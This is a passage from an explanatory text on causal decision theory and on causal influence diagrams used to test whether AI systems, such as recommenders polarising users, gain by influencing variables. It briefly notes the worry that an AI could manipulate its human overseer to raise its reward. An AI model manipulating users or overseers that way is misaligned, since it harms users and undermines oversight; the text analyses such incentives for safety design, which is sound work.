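We now have three answers to what sounds like one question about cancer and not smoking. They belong to three levels, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, associate with seeing, doing and imagining:

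| Level | Question | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is cancer in someone who does not smoke? | 0.076 |
| Intervention | How likely would cancer be if we stopped people smoking? | 0.14 |
| Counterfactual | Would this smoker with cancer have had it if she had not smoked? | 1 |

An agent who confuses the levels of observation and intervention can pick the worse of two treatments. In a clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Suppose age is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below a lower threshold, say 0.2, under treatment 1. Nobody who actually gets treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while 25% of those who get treatment 1 do. But if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover,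 compared with 20% if it gave everyone treatment 1.

Patients who received treatment 1 and did not recover have ages from 0.2 to 0.8. A third of them, those below 0.4, would have recovered with treatment 0. Neither the clinic's records nor an experiment on each treatment would be enough to establish this figure, because nobody sees the same patient's response to both treatments.

CDT needs only the intervention level. For example, if half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise stay ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. In both cases, P(recovery | do(drug)) and P(recovery | do(no drug)) are 0.5. A patient who knows nothing further about herself should therefore value the drug equally in both cases, even though the counterfactuals about individual patients differ. The counterfactual level is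 needed for questions such as whether a recommender gains by shifting its user's opinions, which require a nested counterfactual.

### Cutting the link in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the choice and the prediction are correlated, but the prediction comes too early to be an effect of the choice, and the predictor does not control the agent. Stern infers that they must share a cause, such as the agent's earlier behaviour or state of mind. If we call this cause her disposition, the graph has two branches:

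- disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff
- disposition → choice → payoff

Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box, that everyone acts on their disposition, and that the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. The probability that the opaque box contains the million is then 0.99 given that an agent takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both.

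An intervention on the choice removes the arrow from the disposition to the choice and leaves the other branch unchanged. The million then has probability 0.5 whichever choice we impose. Taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, the same values that imaging gave.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), used graphs like this one to reinterpret the whole dispute. They argued that both camps could use EDT's rule and maximise conditional expected utility. The camps would differ only over whether to condition on the act itself or on an action that brings the act about. We can add this action to the graph of the smoking lesion as a separate variable:

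intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer

Glymour and Meek assume the causal Markov condition, which is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. Two variables can therefore be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have learned something about one of their common effects. The intervention and the lesion share only an effect, so intervening to smoke is no evidence of the lesion, and the probability of cancer given the intervention is 0.14. An evidential theorist who conditions on the intervention will smoke and take both of Newcomb's boxes.

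In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock extended this approach to stranger cases, including ones with crystal balls and time travellers. He also recommended that the two sides use causal models to state their assumptions about a problem and clarify which question they are asking.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern shows that Glymour and Meek's rule can fail when an agent knows something about the future. In the example, an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Suppose the condition has probability 0.1, and that either cause is enough to make a baby underweight. If she intervenes to smoke, the probability of the condition stays at 0.1. If she does not, the condition is the only remaining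 explanation for the low weight, so its probability is 1. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, which conditions on interventions, she should therefore smoke, although smoking cannot change her baby's genes.

### When the agent is unsure of the probabilities

Stern finds that ordinary uncertainty causes a similar problem, even without an oracle. Suppose two meteorologists agree that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are independent. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. You know that one of them is right and consider them equally credible, so your probability for bad air is 0.6. Then it rains in New Orleans. This makes the first meteorologist twice as credible as the second, so your probability for bad air rises to about 0.67, even though the rain did not affect the air in Shanghai and you were sure of that all along.

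An agent's own choice can be evidence in the same way. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives a case that we can apply to smoking. The agent is certain that smoking does not cause cancer, and she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis. But if she intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she does not, it is 0.18. With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth −81 and abstaining −18, so conditioning on the intervention favors abstaining, which is the advice causal theorists wanted to avoid.

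Stern's solution is to return to Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K combines a causal graph with a set of chances, and the agent weights it by her present probability for it:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(do(a) and K)

In Schwarz's case, smoking is now worth 0.5 × (1 − 90) + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −49 and abstaining is worth −50. The choice no longer affects the weights, so smoking is better by 1, the value of its pleasure. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) also describe an agent who does not know the true causal model and uses her beliefs over a family of possible ones. They derive this rule from a causal version of Leonard Savage's axioms of rational preference.

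Stern's formula also addresses James Joyce's complaint that nobody could entertain hypotheses as detailed as Lewis's. A causal model can be small, as long as it includes the common causes of its variables.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue Glymour and Meek's original idea instead. He suggests that a choice is fully the agent's own only if, just before she makes it, every option has the same chance. In Schwarz's case, the chance of intervening to smoke would be 0.5 on both hypotheses, so her choice would not be evidence for either, and the probability of cancer would be 0.5 whatever she did. EDT's rule would then recommend smoking. But people's upbringing, genes and habits seem to make some choices far more likely than others, and it would be odd if none of those choices were fully their own. Stern does not settle whether to accept the suggestion.

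### Does a real choice resemble an outside intervention?

An experiment is the clearest example of an intervention. In another of Schwarz's examples, people who take a certain substance have less of some disease, perhaps because they exercise and care more about their health. If researchers pay volunteers to take the substance, the payment causes the act and is unrelated to its usual causes, so taking the substance is no longer a sign of caring about one's health.

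Pearl argues that common sense requires agents to treat their own choices as interventions. Schwarz replies that the technical meaning of "intervention" is much narrower than the everyday one. Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines her choice in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor makes mistakes only because it has imperfect access to her disposition. Then her choice has no independent cause, so nothing counts as an intervention on it. A robot could easily be in this position, and its designers would still want a decision theory for it.

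Even when an independent cause exists, it may not be something the agent does. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles might occasionally make her take one box. These would count as interventions because they are independent of her disposition. But she does not control them, so advice about which fluctuation to have would be useless to her.

How far a choice resembles an intervention depends on the problem. Sjölander points out that in the smoking lesion problem, if people always followed EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs would determine whether they smoked. The lesion could then affect smoking only through their theory or beliefs. If it affects neither of these, the correlation between smoking and cancer must come from people who don't follow EDT or CDT, and an agent who does follow one of them learns nothing from her choice about whether she has the lesion. She can therefore quite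 reasonably treat the choice as an intervention. This is much less reasonable in Newcomb's problem, where a good predictor may have discovered which theory she follows.

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, accepts that agents should sometimes regard themselves as intervening, sometimes as not intervening, and sometimes as possibly doing either. Each group includes some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he modifies his theory to cover them all. The uncertain cases could heavily favour one-boxing. If an agent averages her evaluations of an act as an intervention and as a non-intervention, weighted by her probability for each, the calculation is the same as for Kment's rule. With a 99% predictor, she should then take both boxes only if her probability that she is intervening is above about 0.999.

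A two-boxer can respond that only interventions are genuine choices, and that advice about what to choose applies only to interventions. On this view, an agent facing Newcomb's predictor should probably conclude that she is not making a genuine choice, but should plan for the unlikely case in which she is. The view is consistent, but it makes CDT's advice irrelevant to most people who ask for it.

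Schwarz thinks causal theorists can avoid the difficulty by not using interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider one causal model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, taking both boxes is $1,000 better by ordinary conditional probability, so Stern's formula needs the weights P(K) but not the do-operator. The same method works for the smoking lesion if each model specifies whether the agent has the lesion, as in Skyrms's calculation. With the present numbers, smoking is worth −13 and abstaining −14, as under the intervention.

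However, the result depends on splitting the hypotheses finely enough. If an agent uses a single model in which the lesion has a chance of 0.2, conditioning on smoking within that model gives 0.275 again. Schwarz's version therefore requires more detailed hypotheses than Stern's, but it does not require the agent's choice to be independent of her character.

### Who picks the variables?

An SCM can give wrong answers if the modeller leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose nobody knows about the lesion, and the model contains only smoking and cancer. The two are correlated, so the causal Markov condition requires an arrow between them, and the arrow must run from smoking to cancer because cancer comes later. P(cancer | do(smoke)) is then 0.275 instead of 0.14, and CDT recommends abstaining.

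The causal Markov condition is therefore plausible only for a set of variables that includes their common causes. Stern concedes that people are rarely sure they have included them all. He thinks an ideally rational agent would add anything she thinks might be a common cause, and divide her confidence between models where it is one and models where it is not.

Bareinboim and colleagues allow for causes that the modeller cannot observe. Unlike Everitt and colleagues, they let two variables share a background term, and they mark this on the graph with a two-headed arrow. In their clinic example, the patient's age is a shared background term if privacy rules hide it from the agent. They add that the division between variables and background terms depends on the observer. A patient's DNA may be a background term for one physician and a variable for another who has the test results, and neither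 model is uniquely right.

Whether a model omits a common cause is a factual question that an experiment could answer. It is harder to decide how to represent the agent. A modeller could add her decision rule as a variable and intervene on that instead of on her action, which in Newcomb's problem might change the prediction. The definition of an SCM does not determine which intervention corresponds to her choice.

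### Do the equations replace similarity?

We did the smoking lesion calculation without comparing the sizes of miracles or the regions over which two worlds match. In this respect, the equations do replace Lewis's ranking, and they can because they start from facts about causation. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he could not use causal facts to decide which worlds were most similar. According to Stern, the philosopher James Woodward thinks this restriction prevented Lewis from giving a natural account of the standard reading.

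However, we cannot also use the equations to explain causation, because they already contain counterfactual assumptions. The equation for cancer specifies what would happen with and without the lesion, for each value of the background term. We can use an SCM to derive the consequences of such assumptions, but we have to get the assumptions from elsewhere.

One of them is counterfactual determinacy, which Gallow's example of the hundred-dollar ticket gave reason to doubt. In an SCM, the background terms determine how a coin would land if the agent bought the ticket, even if she never buys it. The probabilities of winning and losing therefore add up to 1, as Gibbard and Harper's formula requires. Someone who doubts that there is a fact about how the coin would land can still use a causal graph with chances, which is enough for the intervention level and so for CDT.

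The equations also conflict with Lewis's and Stalnaker's logic in one respect, as Rachael Briggs showed in 2012 using Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two executioners fire if and only if the captain signals. Either shot would kill the prisoner. Suppose all of this happens, and consider the claim "if the first executioner had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died".

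To evaluate this claim, we first set the first executioner's variable to "fires", which cuts its link to the captain, and then set the captain's variable to "does not signal". The second executioner does not fire, but the first still does and the prisoner dies, so the claim is true. The first executioner did in fact fire, so by modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A, then B", the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled. But in the original model, neither executioner would have fired without the signal, and the prisoner would have lived.

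The problem arises because making the executioner fire by intervention is different from finding that he fires. An intervention that sets a variable to its actual value changes no other variable, but it deletes an equation, which matters if we then make a second supposition. Stern responds with a revised theory of similarity that gives up modus ponens but still counts every world as one of the closest to itself. His theory agrees with Lewis and Stalnaker about all counterfactuals that do not contain another counterfactual. CDT's counterfactuals, such as "if I took one box, I would get the million", do not contain others, so the conflict has little effect on the theory's use in decisions.

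The conflict with one-boxers is more serious. Park and colleagues observe that, in an SCM, the actual and counterfactual worlds are by definition as similar as possible. The two worlds share every background term and every equation except the one we replace. Pearl's method therefore applies the same judgement about similarity to every case.

Park and colleagues illustrate what the interventional reading leaves out with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if we had observed them attending. In the second case, the student might also have been more motivated. Other researchers have built versions of SCMs that answer the second question, which calls for a backtracking counterfactual. Park and colleagues go further and reject the idea that counterfactuals are a level above interventions,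 because people often imagine alternatives in which nobody intervenes.

A one-boxer can therefore accept the graph of Newcomb's problem, in which the disposition is a common cause, but decline to cut the arrow from the disposition to the choice. If she supposes that she takes one box and reasons back to the disposition that would have led her to do so, her probability of getting the million is 0.99. The graph shows where she and the two-boxer disagree, but gives neither a reason to change their view.

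## How to test whether an AI system gains by influencing something

Engineers who design a recommender may know roughly how posts affect users long before they know which posts the system will show. An SCM also needs an equation for the choice of posts, but that equation won't exist until after training. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a structural causal influence model (SCIM) with equations for every variable except the decision. They also mark one or more variables as utilities, the quantities that training rewards. We can then work out which equation for the decision would score best, and whether part of that score comes from influencing something such as the user's opinions.

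The graph of a SCIM is a causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph with marked decision and utility nodes. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the system observes that variable before it acts. No arrow leaves a utility node.

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well, while Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at its objective. They credit the combination of diagram and equations to A. P. Dawid, who proposed it in 2002. They also build on two of their own earlier papers. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked which variables a system could have an incentive to observe and which it could have an incentive to control. A 2020 workshop paper added SCIMs.

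### A recommender with the decision left blank

Suppose a recommender shows each user either neutral or polarising posts. Neutral posts leave the user's opinion moderate, and polarising posts harden it. The chance of a click depends on both the post and the opinion:

| | Moderate user | Hardened user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Polarising post | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In a SCIM of this example, D is the kind of post, O is the user's opinion after seeing it, and U is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. (U was earlier a formula for valuing acts, but here it is a variable in the model.) The background term r is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10.

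- D has no equation.
- O = hardened if D = polarising, and moderate otherwise.
- U = 1 if r is at most ten times the click rate for D and O, and 0 otherwise.

A policy π supplies the function that the SCIM leaves unspecified for the decision. It takes the system's observations and a random term of its own, and returns a decision. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. We write the expected utility under π as E_π[U], where U is the sum of the model's utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

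This recommender observes nothing, so it can only show one kind of post or mix the two at random. Neutral posts get 0.5 clicks per user, polarising posts get 0.8, and any mixture gets an average in between, so the only optimal policy is to always show polarising posts.

The random term in a policy is independent of every other background term. So once we know what the system observed, its decision gives no further evidence about anything the decision does not influence. Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory then recommend the same act. A model with this independence can represent Newcomb's predictor only if the modeller adds the decision rule as a variable.

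### The instrumental control incentive

Polarising posts get 0.3 more clicks than neutral ones. This could be because they harden opinions, but they might also attract more clicks from everybody, whatever their opinions. To find out whether hardened opinions are responsible, we need to know how many clicks the recommender would get if it still showed polarising posts but opinions stayed as neutral posts would have left them.

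This is a nested counterfactual. In general, U_{X_d} is the utility if the act stays as it is but X takes the value it would have had under act d. We calculate it in three steps, with the same background terms throughout:

1. Set the decision to d and find the value that X would take. Call this value x.
2. Restore the decision that the policy actually makes.
3. Set X to x and recompute U.

For the recommender, let X be the user's opinion and let d be neutral posts. The first step gives a moderate opinion, and the second restores the polarising posts. The third gives the rate at which a moderate user clicks on a polarising post, which is 0.3. If the background term r is from 4 to 8, the user clicks with a hardened opinion but would not have clicked with a moderate one. Those are five of the ten possible values of r, so a moderate opinion lowers the click rate by 0.5.

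Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations]

Here d must differ from the act the policy chooses, because otherwise the two sides are always equal. In the recommender, the two sides are 0.3 and 0.8, so the incentive is present. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the environment only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects the utility.

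We can split the advantage of polarising posts into two parts. If opinions stayed moderate, switching from neutral to polarising posts would lower the click rate from 0.5 to 0.3. Hardening the opinions then raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. Pearl calls this 0.5 increase through opinion a natural indirect effect. Without it, the recommender would get more clicks with neutral posts.

A system can have an instrumental control incentive without changing anything. Suppose polarising posts earned only 0.45 from hardened users instead of 0.8. Neutral posts, which earn 0.5, would then be optimal, and opinions would stay moderate. But if opinions hardened as they would have under polarising posts, the neutral posts would earn 0.4. Since 0.4 differs from 0.5, the incentive is still present, and the recommender gains by leaving opinions alone. A designer who finds such an incentive therefore still has to check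 what the optimal policy does.

### Gain and intention

The original recommender does not necessarily harden opinions on purpose. In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention that uses a similar comparison. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a thesis that extends the 2021 framework, presents their definition beside a second one. Both definitions depend on why a system follows its policy instead of a worse one.

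Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the worse policy would do at least as well as the better one if the effect on X were guaranteed. In the recommender example, suppose users' opinions would harden whatever they read. Neutral posts would then earn 0.4, still less than the 0.8 from polarising posts. The recommender would keep showing polarising posts, so by this definition it does not intend to harden opinions.

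Carey's alternative is to remove the effect on opinion. If opinions stayed as neutral posts would leave them, polarising posts would earn 0.3, less than the 0.5 that neutral posts earn. Polarising posts would lose their advantage, so by this definition the recommender intends to influence opinion.

The definitions give different answers because polarising posts and hardened opinions produce many more clicks together than either does alone. Carey's definition is closer to the instrumental control incentive, which requires only that the number of clicks change, not that it fall below the number the worse policy gets. Both definitions of intention use a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas the incentive depends on how the environment actually works.

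### Value of control

Decision analysts already had a measure of how much someone would gain by controlling a variable. The value of control of X compares the best utility the agent can reach now with the best it could reach if it also chose how X is determined:

max over π and g of E_π[U_g] − max over π of E_π[U]

Here g replaces the equation for X and may use the same inputs. Carey illustrates this with a game in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. A player who can't see the coin earns 0.5 on average. A player who could place the coin heads up would earn 1 every time, so control of the coin is worth 0.5. But the player has no instrumental control incentive on the coin, because the guess doesn't affect how it lands.

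Our recommender is the reverse case, because it has an instrumental control incentive but the value of control is zero. Value of control measures what further control would add. If the recommender could set opinions directly, its best plan would be to harden them and show polarising posts, for a click rate of 0.8, which it already achieves. The instrumental control incentive is present because the click rate would fall by 0.5 if the recommender's posts stopped affecting opinion.

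### What the system observes

Now suppose that only half of users are suggestible, and the rest keep a moderate opinion whatever they read. The recommender can distinguish the two groups. Its optimal policy is to show polarising posts to the suggestible users, for a click rate of 0.8, and neutral posts to the others, for a click rate of 0.5. Its average click rate is 0.65.

If the system could not observe the user's type, polarising posts would earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and neutral posts 0.5. Its best result would be 0.55, which is 0.1 less than when it observes the type. This difference is the value of information.

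The optimal policy also depends on the user's type. If a suggestible user became settled, the recommender would show that user different posts. Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive to cover such cases. A policy responds to X if an intervention on X would change the decision for some setting of the background terms. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

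| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's type | 0.1 | yes | 0.15 | no |
| Opinion after the post | comes too late | no | 0.15 | yes, for suggestible users |
| Click | comes too late | no | 0.35 | yes |

The recommender would gain by making every user suggestible, but its posts cannot do that. It also has no incentive to influence settled users' opinions, which would be the same whichever post they saw. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* finds the same pattern in a general one-step problem. The system would benefit from knowing and controlling the starting state but cannot influence it, whereas it has instrumental control incentives on the next state and the reward.

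Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. Designers want a system to respond to its off switch. They usually do not want a decision about a person to respond to race or gender, and a system can do so without observing either. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school they attend, and the school influences the education that determines their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The best predictor can then ignore gender, but it uses the school, and so it responds to race:

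race → high school → predicted grade

Matt Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the person's race or gender been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it. In the example, the university could remove the incentive by hiding the applicant's school from the model, though this would probably make the model somewhat less accurate.

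### Reading incentives from the graph

Designers often do not have numbers like the click rates we have needed so far, but they may know which variables affect which others, and this is sometimes enough to rule out an incentive. A graph admits an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has the incentive. If the graph does not admit it, no choice of equations and probabilities can produce it.

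The first step is to identify observations that the system can safely ignore. An observation is nonrequisite if the graph implies that, given the decision and the other observations, it provides no further information about the utilities that the decision affects. For example, Mr Jones may notice whether the newspaper has arrived before he decides whether to water his lawn, but this gives him no information about the grass. Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations to the decision gives the minimal reduction of the graph.

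Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion for each concept when there is a single decision. A directed path follows the arrows forwards.

| Concept | The graph admits it for X if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X would be a requisite observation if we added an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
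| Instrumental control incentive | there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

The first criterion applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. In the last criterion, X can also be the utility at the end of the path.

Everitt and colleagues use a slightly larger recommender example, in which the user's original opinions affect both the later opinions and a model of the user that the system consults. All these variables lead to clicks, so the graph admits positive value of control for each. But only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive only on those two. Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system would manipulate its human overseer has the same structure. If the system's actions can affect the overseer's behaviour, and that behaviour affects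 the system's reward, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

It is easy to prove that an instrumental control incentive on X requires a directed path from D through X to a utility. If there is no such path, then either no directed path runs from D to X or none runs from X to a utility.

- Suppose no directed path runs from D to X. Then neither D nor anything that D affects has a part in determining X. With the background terms fixed, X has the same value under act d as under the actual decision. Setting it to that value changes nothing else, so U_{X_d} = U.
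- Suppose no directed path runs from X to a utility. Then the utilities are the same whatever value we give X, so again U_{X_d} = U.

The equality holds for every policy and every setting of the background terms. It therefore holds on average under every optimal policy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

Carey sets out the proof of the other direction, which constructs an example. Suppose the path exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the copying would carry that 0 to the utility, and the system would get 0. The incentive is present in this SCIM, so the graph admits it. Therefore, no criterion that uses only the graph can be better.

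However, a graph can admit an incentive that a particular system does not have. Return to the recommender that knows nothing about its users, and change the click rates:

| | Moderate user | Hardened user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising post | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Posts still affect opinion, and opinion still affects clicks on polarising posts, so the graph is the same as before. But neutral posts are now optimal and earn 0.5 whatever the user's opinion, so there is no instrumental control incentive. A path in the graph is therefore necessary for the incentive but not sufficient. Carey points out that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it. Variables are statistically dependent in almost every model whose graph allows dependence, and something similar may be true of incentives.

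By these criteria, any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on X also admits positive value of control, because the second half of the path leads from X to a utility. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe the incentive as a refinement of value of control. This is correct for graphs, but a particular system can have the incentive when the value of control is zero, as our first recommender does.

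### What the modeller has to know

These conclusions are reliable only if the graph is accurate. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem for designed systems than it might seem, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices, such as what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. But design documents can't establish how posts affect a user's opinions.

Data from the running system may not show whether it gains by influencing a variable either. Carey gives two models in which the decision D is 0 or 1 and W = D. In one model U = W + D, and in the other U = 2 × D. Every policy produces the same data in both. The optimal decision in both is D = 1, which gives U = 2. If D stayed at 1 but W took the value it would have under D = 0, U would be 0 + 1 = 1 in the first model and still 2 in the second. Only the first model therefore has an instrumental control incentive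 on W.

Our first recommender has the same problem. Its logs would show a click rate of 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.8 for polarising ones. They would never show the rate of 0.3 for polarising posts seen by users who stay moderate, because nobody who sees a polarising post stays moderate. The logs would look the same if polarising posts earned 0.8 from everyone, but then the system would have no incentive to influence opinion. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to vary opinion separately from the posts, or find otherwise similar users who read polarising posts without being swayed. In more complicated models, such as the one with the clinic's patients, even an experiment may not be enough. Carey notes that researchers sometimes cannot measure a nested counterfactual without further assumptions.

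The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. If polarising posts earned 0.50 from moderate users and 0.51 from hardened ones, they would still be optimal, but their effect on opinion would be worth only 0.01. The arrows would be the same as in the original recommender, where that effect is worth 0.5. We need the equations to calculate the size of the gain. Carey adds that with enough experimental data, researchers might directly measure the safety property they care about, and would then have little use for the graph. The criteria are most useful when we know which variables affect which others, but not by how much.

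A further difficulty is deciding what to mark as the decision and the utility. Carey gives an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about Q-learning, a method in which a program learns to score each action by the reward it expects to follow and then takes the action with the highest score. One natural diagram marks the reward as the utility:

action → next state → reward

This graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But we could instead treat only the part of the program that compares scores as the agent. Its utility is the score, which depends on the current state and the action but not on the next state. The next state is then no longer on a path from the action to the utility, so the incentive disappears, although the program is the same. Carey concedes that the program's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to its reward. A designer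 could therefore make a worrying incentive disappear by defining the agent more narrowly, and so should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable definitions.

### Several decisions

Most AI systems act more than once, and an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens only for the digits 9 and 9. A system that enters 9 first has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because that digit now determines whether the lock opens. If it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

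We can still use the criterion to rule out incentives by picking one decision and treating the others as ordinary variables with unknown equations. If no directed path runs from that decision through X to a utility, the system has no instrumental control incentive on X at that decision, whatever it does elsewhere. We can also treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but then we can't tell which act an incentive belongs to.

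Neither method works well when other agents adapt. The definitions compare the actual environment with one in which the system has more control or more information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a rival who knew about such a change might behave differently. In a game, having more information can even leave an agent worse off, because others become more cautious around it.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend SCIMs to represent recurring decisions and agents with limited memory, and to let modellers join small models into larger ones. Other researchers use CIDs to state problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

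### Influence that brings no gain

A system can also influence something without gaining from it. Suppose that, whatever a user's opinion, polarising posts earn 0.8 and neutral posts earn 0.5, and that polarising posts still harden opinions. The recommender would earn 0.8 even if opinions stayed moderate, so it has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. But its optimal policy shows polarising posts to everyone, so everyone's opinion hardens, as in the original recommender.

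In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman used the recommender graph to criticise the concept. The framework's developers agreed, in a reply beneath the post, that an agent may still influence a variable that it has no control incentive on. They originally called the concept a "control incentive". Everitt and colleagues explain that they added "instrumental" to make clear that the concept does not cover side effects.

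Carey includes them by defining an impact incentive. We choose a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of X, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy puts X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy. Suppose the baseline policy is to show neutral posts, and the distance between hardened and moderate opinions exceeds the threshold. Then both the original recommender and the new one have an impact incentive on opinion.

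A graph admits an impact incentive on X if directed paths run from the decision to X and to some utility, even if X has no effect on the utility. This criterion covers side effects but rules out far fewer variables. If posts affect clicks at all, it rules out only the variables that posts do not affect.

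## Changing the objective so that influence brings no gain

A designer can try to remove an unwanted instrumental control incentive by changing what training rewards. The incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility, so breaking that path is enough. Designers usually can't stop the decision from affecting the variable. A recommender, for example, has to show posts, and posts affect opinions. But designers can make the utility depend on a value that the decision does not affect, such as the opinion the user held beforehand, or the one the user would have held after some other decision.

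Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to the recommender. Instead of rewarding real clicks, training rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts now have two separate effects:

- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → predicted clicks ← model of original opinions

The graph no longer has a directed path from influenced opinions to a utility node, so it does not admit an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It still admits one on predicted clicks, so the system gains by choosing posts that suit the user.

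In our recommender example, users start out moderate, so neutral posts now score higher, 0.5 to 0.3. Real clicks fall from 0.8 to 0.5 per user. The company had been getting the extra 0.3 clicks per user by hardening opinions.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves after declining one. The user accepts a cat post with probability 0.5 and a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post will accept every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97. If the site's prediction of clicks ignores the new interest in pandas, it values the panda posts at only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.66, and the site shows cats.

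### What the predictor learns from

The redesign works only if the model correctly predicts what a user with the original opinions would click on. If the company trains it on ordinary logs, which contain no clicks by moderate users on polarising posts, the model learns the hardened users' rate of 0.8 and applies it to users who are still moderate. Polarising posts then score higher again, 0.8 to 0.5, even though the reward no longer depends on how the user's opinion changes.

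Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the model on posts that users saw individually. If a single polarising post is not enough to harden an opinion, such data will contain the missing rate of 0.3. The commenter agrees that this could work but points out that it leaves much less training data, so the recommendations may be much worse.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a case that is harder to fix. A mobile game makes money by selling weapons, and its software matches each new player with an opponent who carries either a longsword or a flashy mace. The weapons are equally good, and new players know this, but losing to the mace makes them overrate it. The longsword costs $5 and the mace $20. The designers don't want the software to profit from distorting players' judgement, so they reward it for the purchases that players would make if they still ranked the weapons as they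 did at first.

However, losing to the mace also teaches players how to use one. Nobody in the data has learned to use a mace without also coming to overrate it, so the data fit two explanations equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they overrate it. With their original ranking they would spend $5, so the software gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the mace.
- Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. With their original ranking they would still spend $20, so the software keeps choosing that opponent.

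More data may include a few players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The software would then treat all its players based on what this artist did. The designers could also hold players' knowledge of the game fixed, but each additional variable they fix leaves the software fewer legitimate ways to increase sales.

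### Path-specific objectives

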